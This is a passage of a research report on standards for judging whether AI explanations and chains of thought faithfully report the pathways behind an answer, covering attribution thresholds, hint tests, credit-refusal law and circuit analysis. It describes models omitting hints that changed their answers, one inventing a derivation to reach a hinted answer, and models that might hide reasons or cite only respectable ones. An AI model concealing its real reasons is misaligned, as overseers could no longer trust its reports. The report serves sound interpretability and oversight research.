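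The standard is inadequate for finding a small but forbidden influence. An auditor may want to know whether a leaked answer or an applicant's ethnicity changed a decision, even if it added little to the score. Under this standard, an explanation could omit that influence unless its attribution score was at least as high as that of every legitimate pathway.

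## Should an explanation mention every pathway above a contribution threshold?

A threshold standard requires an explanation to mention every pathway whose credit is above a cut-off, so it can include influences that an explanation may omit under the dominant-pathway standard. The cut-off is harder to choose. For 27 + 48, moving it slightly changes whether "I remembered it" is faithful.

### Two kinds of cut-off

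Under the simpler rule, an explanation has to mention every pathway i whose Shapley value φ(i) is at least a threshold t. For 27 + 48, the Shapley values are 2/3 for A (recall) and 1/6 each for B (rough size) and C (last digit). The explanation "I remembered it" passes at t = 0.2, because only A reaches the threshold, but fails at t = 0.15, because all three pathways do.

The alternative is to set a share of the total credit and require the explanation to mention the smallest set of pathways whose scores add up to at least that share. If the share is 80%, A alone falls short at 67%, but A and B together reach 83%, as do A and C. "I remembered it, and I also worked out that the last digit was 5" therefore passes, since it mentions A and C. This is odd because the explanation includes only half of a computation, and a reader who hears about C but not B doesn't learn that the model could compute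 the sum.

Both rules go wrong here because they treat B and C separately. Together B and C have 1/3 of the credit, but each has less than 0.2, so an explanation can leave out computing altogether at that cut-off. If the researcher merges B and C first, recall and computing score 1/2 each, and under either rule the explanation must mention both. It makes sense to merge pathways that work only in combination before applying any cut-off.

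The two rules differ most when many pathways share the credit. The Shapley values add up to 1 here, so if none is negative, at most 1/t pathways can reach a cut-off of t. A cut-off of 0.2 therefore keeps explanations to five pathways or fewer. But when many copies of one fact split the credit, it's possible that no pathway reaches the cut-off, and then an explanation that mentions nothing would pass. The share rule never allows an empty explanation, but it can require a very long one. If 21 pathways have equal credit, an explanation must mention 17 of them to cover an 80% share.

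The effect of t also depends on how credit is measured. At t = 0.2, the explanation would have to mention all three pathways if credit is measured by Banzhaf values or degrees of responsibility, but none of them if it is measured by leave-one-out scores.

Sampling error can also put a pathway on the wrong side of the threshold. If a researcher estimates B's score of 1/6 from 100 random orders, the standard error is about 0.04, more than twice the distance between 1/6 and a threshold of 0.15. The researcher would need about 2,000 orders for that distance to equal two standard errors.

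Neither rule requires an explanation to mention a pathway that pushed against the answer, since its score is negative. A researcher who wants explanations to include pathways that pushed strongly against the answer can compare the absolute value of each score with t.

### Scoring soundness and completeness

Instead of passing or failing an explanation, a researcher can score its soundness and completeness with two measures from information retrieval, precision and recall. (Recall in this sense has nothing to do with pathway A.) Let E be the set of pathways or steps that the explanation names, R the set of pathways that really contributed, and T the set of pathways with scores of at least t. Then

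precision = |E ∩ R| / |E|

recall = |E ∩ T| / |T|

Precision is the proportion of the named pathways that are real (in R), and recall is the proportion of the required pathways (T) that the explanation names. Information retrieval normally uses one set for both measures. Using T for both here would penalise an explanation for truthfully naming a pathway that scores just below t.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall at t = 0.15 | Recall at t = 0.2 |
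|---|---|---|---|
| "I remembered it" | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| "I worked it out", taken to mean B and C | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| The school method, taken literally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| "I remembered it and also worked it out from the rough size and last digit" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the school method's three steps, only adding the units has a counterpart in the model.

The two measures are more informative apart than combined into a single number, usually their harmonic mean, because the combined score can be the same for an explanation that only omits pathways and one that invents them. At t = 0.15, "I remembered it" would score 0.5, and so would an explanation that named A, B and C along with six invented pathways.

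Recall can also weight pathways by their contribution, if we divide the combined credit of the named pathways by the credit of all pathways. "I remembered it" then scores 2/3 and "I worked it out" scores 1/3, whatever the threshold.

Precision measures only part of soundness, because it doesn't depend on whether an explanation describes the connections between pathways correctly. For example, "I estimated the size and used the estimate to find the last digit" mentions B and C and has a precision of 1, even though B does not feed into C.

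### Requirements for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought:

- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference to the answer. A step is irrelevant if the model would give the same answer after someone replaced the step with its negation.
- Causal dependence: the answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on something else. In one example, the correct perimeter of a triangle is 30 cm, but the prompt includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model might copy that line and answer 32 cm without mentioning where it came from.
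- Completeness: the reasoning "discloses all critical causal aspects" of the conclusion.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the proper standards of logic or law.

They call the four requirements jointly necessary but also say soundness in this sense is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly. The second position is more convincing.

Redundant pathways create a conflict between relevance and completeness because the relevance test is a leave-one-out test. Suppose a model works out a sum in writing while also recalling the result. Negating a written step doesn't change the answer, so the step counts as irrelevant. Barez and colleagues accept this consequence and say that steps violate the relevance requirement when redundancy makes them unnecessary. But if both routes contributed to the answer, completeness requires the explanation to include both.

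Barez and colleagues also describe a weaker standard, the causal chain of thought. Each written step must correspond to activity inside the model that measurably affects later steps and the final answer. The text may describe only one of several pathways, so it can be causal without being faithful. They still consider it better than a chain of thought with irrelevant steps, because the steps it shows did contribute. A causal chain of thought needs high precision but has no minimum recall.

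### Hint tests

It is rarely feasible to score every pathway in a large model, so most evidence about omissions comes from hint tests. A typical test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
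4. Count how often the chain of thought in those cases mentions the hint.

This is a threshold standard applied to a single factor. If v is 1 when the model gives the hinted answer and 0 otherwise, the hint has a leave-one-out score of 1 in every case the researcher keeps, so the explanation would have to mention it under any cut-off up to 1. Leave-one-out works here because the hint points away from the answer the model would have given without it. A hint that agreed with that answer might also contribute, but leave-one-out wouldn't detect this because removing the hint wouldn't change the answer.

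A hint test measures recall for one factor, the hint, which is part of the prompt and not an internal pathway. Barez and colleagues point out that a low rate of mentioning hints indicates unfaithful explanations, but a high rate does not show that the explanation's other steps matter or that it mentions everything important.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) reports the best-known results, from tests of two models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint in the prompt had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found that chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is unlikely to be the main reason for the omissions.

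Young used the same six types of hint to test 12 open-weight models, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. The study covered 498 questions and 41,832 runs, and the hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge consistency hints (35.5%) and sycophancy hints (53.9%), which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

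These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, not 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports a further source of variation in its title. When Young used three methods to judge whether the same texts acknowledged the hint, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

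Which text counts as the explanation also matters. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their replies. A simpler possibility is that short replies have less room for acknowledgements and some of the keyword matches in the reasoning are passing mentions. Either way, a user who sees only the reply learns much less about the hint.

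The kind of hint can make an even larger difference. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a helpful hint supports a conclusion the model is already reaching by its own reasoning, so the two are partly redundant. If so, a high acknowledgment rate for harmful hints would be weak evidence of how well a model reports parallel pathways.

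### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint that had changed the answer.

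They then applied two other tests to the chains of thought that had failed. One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings more than 20% of the failures passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. The other test makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. It counts the chain of thought as faithful if unlearning at least one step changes the answer the model gives when it doesn't write out its reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the failures they could test this way passed.

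But these tests measure whether the written reasoning affects the answer, so a chain of thought can pass both and still omit the hint. The results therefore suggest that many explanations come close to being causal but fail the threshold standard. They leave open whether that omission should count as unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model that omits the hint once might mention it on another attempt. They sampled 128 responses per question and calculated faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint:

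faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over questions

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts made little difference. The paper concludes that omissions of the professor hint are largely cases of incompleteness.

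That conclusion is too strong. If 10 of 100 responses mention the hint, faithful@k rises from 0.10 for one attempt to about 0.84 for 16, even if the mentions occur at random. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random mentions would not produce a steady rise, but the formula gives one for any hint that the model sometimes mentions. They also argue that random mentions would produce similar growth for all three hints. But a hint that the model almost never mentions would have a nearly flat curve, so different base rates could explain the difference between hints. Users also normally see one explanation rather than the best of 16.

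Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which the hint can affect the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and chain of thought c. Let x′ be the prompt with the hint, and c′ the chain of thought that the model wrote after seeing it. Averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the probability is 0.10 with neither change, 0.30 when only the prompt contains the hint, and 0.35 when only the chain of thought comes from the hinted run. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.25. In actual tests, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect of the professor hint in all three small models on every dataset, even though the chains of thought didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata hints, and smaller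 for black squares.

A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint can still carry the hint's influence to the answer. But readers see only the arguments, not the hint that led the model to write them. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem given with a hint that the answer is 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and invented a cosine value of 0.8 to make its derivation reach that answer. Its explanation omits the hint and also presents a false derivation as the model's reasoning. Measuring precision would detect the false derivation, whereas a hint test records only the omission.

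The labels in Zaman and Srivastava's study are also unreliable. They used a language model to judge whether each text mentioned the hint, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were correct, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These errors roughly cancel in the overall rate, since they imply about 1.16 real mentions for every reported one. They matter more for faithful@k, where one false positive among 16 responses counts as a success. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the other two tests on texts that contained no wording from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

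Zaman and Srivastava leave open the case most relevant to parallel pathways. A model might reach its answer by one pathway that uses the hint and another that doesn't, and describe only the second. Or it might use a single pathway that depends on the hint and not mention the hint. Faithful@k can't distinguish these cases. Zaman and Srivastava say that doing so would require experiments in which researchers already know which pathways are active.

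A 2024 forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that a difficult human decision can depend on a huge number of factors, some unconscious, and that nobody expects a person to list them all. The post also argues that much of the research tests whether the answer depends only on the chain of thought, rather than whether the chain of thought is accurate. A model could fail that test while giving an accurate account. If a question is easy, the model may work out the answer before writing anything, and then report that work in both the written reasoning and the answer. A model could also pass the test while hiding its reasons in a code that readers can't detect.

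In reply to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate the problem, but say that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. This explains why omissions matter, but it doesn't show that they are unfaithful. Barez and colleagues respond more fully to the comparison with people, arguing that people in critical jobs can be cross-examined against documents and other evidence, that training can teach a model to hide its objectives, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts. These are good reasons to expect models to disclose more than people do, but they don't imply that a model should disclose everything.

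Whether an omission misleads depends largely on what readers will infer from the rest of the explanation. A derivation that ends in the hinted answer gives readers reason to believe that the derivation produced it. If the hint produced the answer instead, leaving it out is a serious omission, even if every line of the derivation is correct. An explanation openly labeled as one reason among several does not give that impression.

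### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law already requires lenders to disclose the important factors in a decision, but not all of them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse an application. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, those reasons must be specific and indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the decision. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the required credit score is not enough.

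The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. That applies even if a factor's connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of a car. These rules require soundness and limited completeness, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

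Lenders can choose among several methods to select the reasons. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and another compares it with the average among all applicants. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. The two methods can rank the factors differently, as in this invented case:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
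|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 28 |
| Payment history | 30 | 38 | 40 |

This applicant falls furthest short on length of residence (by 15 points) when compared with applicants who just passed, but on income (by 25 points) when compared with all applicants. The CFPB accepts either method, and any other that gives substantially similar results, so even a simple scoring system has no single correct ranking of reasons.

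The requirements on refusal notices appear to have survived recent rule changes. The April 2026 amendments, summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, concern discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes. However, the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that in May 2025 the agency withdrew its 2022 circular on refusal notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, so lenders that use such algorithms have less official guidance on applying the regulation.

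The precedent is limited because the reasons are input factors such as income, not internal pathways, and because a points system scores each factor separately, so lenders avoid most of the problems that redundancy causes. The closest parallel to pathways is a rule for lenders that combine automatic scoring with human judgement. If the applicant fails at one stage, the CFPB requires the reasons to come from that stage. If the score is borderline and a person then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. The advice about four reasons still applies to the combined list.

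### Who should set the cut-off?

The choice of threshold t depends on how much harm an omission could do and how much detail the reader can use. The mathematics of credit scores doesn't determine it. An applicant who wants to know what to improve may need only a few reasons, while an auditor looking for hidden influences needs a much lower threshold. Barez and colleagues say it is still an open question what tests and guarantees should be required for explanations in critical fields.

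Even a low threshold can miss forbidden influences, since a tiny contribution can tip an answer. It is better to have a separate rule that an explanation must mention any forbidden factor that changed the answer, however small its contribution. Credit law also treats forbidden factors separately. A lender may not discriminate by race or religion at all, so disclosing that it did would not make a loan refusal lawful.

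Zaman and Srivastava complain that hint tests impose a priority among the factors behind a decision. They do, but an auditor may have good reason to prioritize a leaked answer over ordinary reasoning, provided the test's purpose is clear. Zaman and Srivastava also warn that developers could train models to mention the artificial hints used in tests without making them more likely to disclose real influences.

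Developers should not be the only ones to choose the threshold t, because they have an interest in their models passing. Whoever sets t should also fix the value function, the ablation method and the rules for grouping pathways before anyone calculates the scores. Otherwise, if t is 0.1, a developer could split a pathway that scores 0.24 into four parts that score 0.06 each, and the explanation would not have to mention any of them.

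## Is it enough to name any one sufficient pathway?

Naming one sufficient pathway is enough if the claim is only that this pathway would have produced the answer, but not if readers will assume that no other pathway was at work. Most people would assume that on reading "I remembered it".

Under the sufficient-pathway standard, an explanation that names a set of pathways E passes if v(E) ≥ s, where s is a level chosen in advance, such as 0.9. For 27 + 48, "I remembered it" (A) and "I estimated the size and worked out the last digit" (B and C) both pass at any level up to 1, but "I worked out the last digit" (C alone) fails.

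An explanation can also pass while naming more than it needs to, since {A, C} is sufficient too. A stricter version requires a minimal sufficient set, which is one that stops being sufficient if any member is removed. Here the minimal sets are {A} and {B, C}. "I remembered it, and I also worked out that the last digit was 5" fails this version, but it passes if an explanation only has to cover 80% of the credit.

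### Why credit scores can't replace v(E)

B and C are sufficient together, even though they hold only a third of the Shapley credit between them. In the example of the hint that tips the answer, by contrast, recall has 86% of the credit, but recall alone can't beat the rival. If v records which answer wins, an explanation has to name the hint as well. If v is the answer's score, recall alone reaches 0.86 of the full value, so the explanation may omit the hint at any s up to 0.86.

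Even a complete list of Shapley values may not show whether a pathway is sufficient on its own. The three pathways have the same Shapley values in the model for 27 + 48 as in a second model that needs A together with either B or C. In the second model, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, so "I remembered it", which names only A, would not be a sufficient explanation.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* contains a more extreme case, which concerns the inputs of a small model. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 or 3/2, depending on the second. When both inputs are 1, the first guarantees the output and the second is irrelevant. The value function is again the average output over matching cases:

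| Known inputs | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| First only | 1 |
| Second only | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

The first input adds 1/4 if it comes first in the order and −1/4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second input's Shapley value is 1/4, so anyone who picked the input with the most credit would pick the one that made no difference.

Checking a given explanation directly is also cheaper, because it takes a single value of v instead of one for every set of pathways. That value is usually an average over many runs, so it needs a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, works out how many runs this takes. If each run gets a score between 0 and 1, an estimate within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ needs at most

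n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 738. The formula assumes that the experimenter chose n beforehand. Someone who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good needs wider intervals, which Asiaee also supplies. He points out that the choice of interventions changes the claim itself. A test that swaps each internal variable with probability 0.1 certifies something much milder than one that swaps each with probability 0.5.

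### The pathway must have been active

If naming any one sufficient pathway is enough, an explanation could name a silent backup, which could have produced the answer but did nothing to produce it. Shapley values also give credit to such backups.

The standard therefore needs a second condition, that the named pathways were active in the actual run. An experimenter can test this by holding the members of E at their normal activity while ablating everything else, which also separates redundant pathways from backups. A pathway that was only slightly active will usually fall short of s.

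The condition matters in practice because backups can be very effective. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) first described the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three main heads reduced the correct name's lead by only 5%. If a test let the backups respond, they could count as sufficient even though they normally do little.

Some researchers would accept an explanation even if the pathway it names was inactive when the model answered. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute over this. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the model. That is a fair defence if an engineer wants to steer the model, but it doesn't help someone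 who wants to know how the model reached a particular answer.

### Sufficient reasons in logic

Research on simpler classifiers already uses a standard of this kind. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, dates the modern field to 2018 and 2019. Researchers look for sets of input features that guarantee a decision whatever values the other features take, and they use automated proof to establish the guarantee. *ExplAIner* (2026) lists several names for a minimal set of this kind: abductive explanation, sufficient reason, prime implicant and minimal sufficient reason.

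Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, illustrate the idea with college admissions. Their classifier admits applicants who pass an entrance exam and meet at least one of three further conditions: they have applied before, they have high grades, or they have work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. His admission has two sufficient reasons:

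- He passed the exam and has applied before.
- He passed the exam and has work experience.

Passing the exam with high grades would also guarantee admission, but it can't be a reason for admitting Greg, because he doesn't have high grades. Darwiche and Hirth therefore require a sufficient reason to be true of the actual applicant. The activity condition likewise excludes pathways that would be sufficient for the answer but were not active when the model produced it.

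*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) notes that one decision can have minimal sufficient sets of different sizes. One way to choose among them is to take the smallest, which for 27 + 48 means choosing {A} over {B, C}. This is a weak reason to prefer {A}, because the difference in size disappears if the researcher counts B and C as one computing pathway.

An experimenter who has found every minimal way to break an answer can derive every minimal sufficient set without further experiments. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* explains that each minimal sufficient set is a minimal set that shares at least one member with every minimal set of features whose change could alter the prediction. For the sum, the smallest ablations that remove the answer are {A, B} and {A, C}. A set that shares a member with both must contain either A or both B and C, which gives {A} and {B,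 C} again.

Darwiche and Hirth call the combination of all the sufficient reasons the complete reason. For 27 + 48 it would be "A, or B and C together". *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) has an example of the same form, in which one positive result is enough alone and two others are enough as a pair. It also includes a warning that the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially. If a model had twelve pathways and any six were sufficient, there would be 924 minimal sufficient sets. A single formula, here "at least six of the twelve", can be far shorter than the list.

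### Three criteria for a circuit

Circuits researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything outside it. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary and John task. They replaced the activity of the other heads with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information but removes information about which name occurs twice.

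They judged the circuit by three criteria. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average lead of the correct name over the wrong one. C \ K and M \ K are the circuit and the whole model with the components in K ablated.

- Faithfulness: the circuit does the task about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the two remain similar when they lose the same components, so |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every K within C.
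- Minimality: for each component c there is some K such that ablating c as well as K changes the circuit's performance noticeably.

"Faithfulness" here means only that the circuit is sufficient. The circuit did fairly well on this test, with a lead of 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56. But a simpler circuit did better, coming within 0.1 of the model, even though it left out the backup heads and two heads that lower the correct name's score.

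Wang and colleagues designed the completeness criterion to catch redundancy. They imagine a model with two identical circuits, each faithful by itself. If K is the entire first circuit, ablating K leaves nothing of that circuit, but the model still does the task perfectly using the second.

Both short explanations of 27 + 48 fail the same test. When K is {A}, the circuit {A} scores 0, but the model still has B and C and scores 1. When K is {B}, the circuit {B, C} scores 0, but the model still has A and scores 1. Of the five sufficient sets, only {A, B, C} is complete. It is also minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense, since B and C each make a difference once A is off, and A makes a difference once B is off. It is not minimal in the logical sense, because it remains sufficient without A, so the two literatures use "minimal" for nearly opposite requirements when pathways are redundant.

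The 26-head circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing K. When K was a random set of heads or a whole class of similar heads, the circuit stayed close to the model, while the simpler circuit failed these tests. When they built K one head at a time to make the gap between the 26-head circuit and the model as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's original lead. The 26-head circuit had therefore missed something, although the sets that exposed the gap mixed different kinds of head and had no obvious interpretation.

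Completeness is too strict a standard for explaining a single answer. A circuit for the Mary and John task can meet it only by including the backup heads, which matter mainly when the main heads are removed. The criterion measures how well the circuit predicts the model's response to damage, not how well it identifies what produced the answer.

### Two pathways and three equally good circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves a related result for a very small system with one input X, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two pathways, P and Q, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. The paper calls these pathways A and B, but this report renames them to avoid confusion with the pathways in the sum.

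There are four candidate circuits: neither pathway, P alone, Q alone, and both. To find a circuit's prediction, the experimenter sets every pathway outside it to 0. Three of the four are perfect if judged only on whether they give the right output for each X. With P alone, the output equals P, which equals X, and the output also equals X with Q alone or with both. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1, which happens with probability p.

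Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one that contains both pathways, but P and Q remain tied. Swapping P and Q doesn't change the system, so no preference that treats them alike can break the tie. A researcher who reports P must have chosen it arbitrarily or used information that didn't come from the test.

Intervening on one pathway at a time distinguishes the candidate circuits. The experimenter sets the pathway to a chosen value in the full system and in each circuit that contains it. A circuit that leaves out the pathway implies that the intervention will have no effect.

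| Test | Full system | P alone | Q alone | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, P set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, Q set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, P set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, Q set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both pathways matches the system in every row. The paper's proof relies on the tests that set a pathway to 1, but the ablations in the last two rows would also be enough. They rule out the single-pathway circuits in the same way as Wang and colleagues' completeness test.

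If researchers have not run such interventions, the paper recommends reporting every candidate that fits, for example by writing "either pathway suffices". More tests can shorten the list of exact fits but never lengthen it. In a large network, the right tests are hard to find because pathways may be redundant on some prompts and not on others.

This result counts against the claim "P is the mechanism" but not against "P is sufficient", which is true in the example and stays true after every intervention in the table. Whether it is enough to name one sufficient pathway therefore depends on which of these claims an explanation makes.

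### How many circuits can fit a small network

Two pathways allow only a few candidate explanations, but real networks can have many more. Méloux and colleagues counted them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Then they searched for explanations in two directions.

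In the first search, they listed every possible circuit, ran each one on its own, and kept the 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of those circuits, they looked for ways to describe its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 descriptions, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The second search began with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry out their intermediate steps. A match counted only if swapping activity between runs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. The search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

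Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks trained to compute simple logic functions. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. The counts from the first search are too low because it skipped circuits that used most of the network.

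Many of the circuits counted in these figures probably overlap heavily, or differ only in a component that has no effect on the output, so the figures don't mean that a tiny network has hundreds of thousands of separate routes to its answer. The sum, for example, has five sufficient sets but only two minimal ones. Many of the explanations also describe the same circuit in different terms. This is a separate problem for explanations in words, because a sufficient circuit may have several equally accurate descriptions.

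It is also unclear how these counts would change for language models. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks that learned several functions at once had fewer, at least up to four functions, and a language model is very large and trained on a huge range of tasks. Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone that could do those layers' part of the task. They argue, reasonably, that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

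### Citing the most respectable reason

If a model has several sufficient pathways, its explanations could always describe the one that sounds best. Training could encourage this by rewarding explanations that people approve of. Each explanation would be true and meet the standard, but readers might never learn about the other pathways.

Darwiche and Hirth's work on bias shows how much an explanation can hide by naming only one sufficient reason. Suppose a college admits applicants who have good grades and who passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Sex and home town are protected features, which the college should not use. Bob is a man with good grades who failed the exam and comes from a rich town. He has two sufficient reasons for admission, and each includes a protected feature, so an explanation that names either one reveals the problem.

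Suppose a classifier admits Lisa, who has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her grades and the exam are one sufficient reason for the decision, and her grades and her home town are another. The first sounds much better, and citing it alone doesn't misrepresent the decision about Lisa, since she would have got in wherever she came from. But the second reveals that the classifier is biased, because two women with good grades who failed the exam would get different decisions if only one came from a rich town.

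Darwiche and Hirth prove both points in general. A decision is biased (changing only protected features could reverse it) if and only if every sufficient reason for it includes a protected feature. A classifier is biased if and only if at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that includes one. Naming any one sufficient reason therefore can't hide a biased decision, but it can hide a biased classifier.

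The same applies to a leaked answer in a prompt. If the model would have answered differently without the leak, every sufficient set contains the pathway that carries the leaked answer, so an explanation that omits that pathway fails. If the model also recalled the answer, "I remembered it" passes even though it omits the leak. Here the leak doesn't change the answer, but it may decide the answer to a question where recall fails.

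One argument for the standard is that the explanation is true and can present its reason as one of several. Similarly, a chain of thought can be "causal" in Barez and colleagues' sense even if it describes only one of several pathways. But the wording matters. Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason. They would not say that the college admitted Greg because he passed the exam and had work experience, since passing the exam and having applied before would also have been sufficient. By that rule, the model can correctly say "remembering it was enough" but not "I said 75 because I remembered it."

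They also define a type of statement for cases with more than one reason. For the sum, the statement is "the model would have said 75 even if it had not remembered the answer, because it had the rough size and the last digit". This is accurate because {B, C} is the only minimal sufficient set left once A is off. This statement and "remembering it was enough" together contain the same information as the complete reason.

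A general disclaimer that other reasons may exist is much less useful than a specific label. It would be just as true of a model whose explanation left out nothing important, so it would not warn anyone about Lisa's case. To write a specific label, someone must look for the other sufficient sets, and the model's own explanation may not make that possible. An auditor who is worried about one forbidden pathway doesn't need the full list. If switching on more pathways never removes the answer, the auditor only needs to find one set S that doesn't produce the answer until the forbidden pathway is added. That pathway then belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, even if the explanation never mentions it.

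## Can behavioural tests replace matching the mechanism?

Behavioural tests can replace matching the mechanism when the goal is only to predict the model's answers on inputs like those tested. They can't establish which pathways produced a particular answer, because different mechanisms can give the same answers to every test question.

Under the behavioural standard, an explanation is good if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. A tester can check this without calculating credit scores or looking inside the network. But the tester has to decide which inputs count as related, and that choice can change the verdict as much as the choice of cut-off does under the threshold standard.

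### Four kinds of sum

This test is simplest if we treat B and C as one computing pathway. The model gets a sum right if it has memorised that sum, if its computing pathway can handle it, or both.

Suppose three observers each read a different explanation of why the model answered 75 to 27 + 48. All three know which sums the model has memorised and which it can compute, and each takes their explanation literally. The last three columns show their predictions for other sums.

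| Memorised? | Computing works? | Model's answer | "I remembered it" | "I worked it out" | "Either was enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Yes | No | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| No | Yes | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| No | No | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The explanations "I remembered it" and "I worked it out" each lead to three correct predictions out of four. "Either was enough", which covers both pathways, leads to all four.

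That result depends on testing all four kinds of sum. If the tester uses only familiar sums that the model can also compute, all three observers are right every time, although two of the explanations omit a pathway. If the tester adds sums that the model has never seen, "I remembered it" starts to fail, but "I worked it out" still ties with "either was enough". The behavioural standard then ranks "I worked it out" above "I remembered it", whereas recall had the largest Shapley value when B and C counted separately.

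More generally, let q be the share of test sums that the model has memorised but can't compute, and r the share that it can compute but hasn't memorised. "I worked it out" then has accuracy 1 − q and "I remembered it" has accuracy 1 − r, so a tester can make either explanation look better by choosing the sums.

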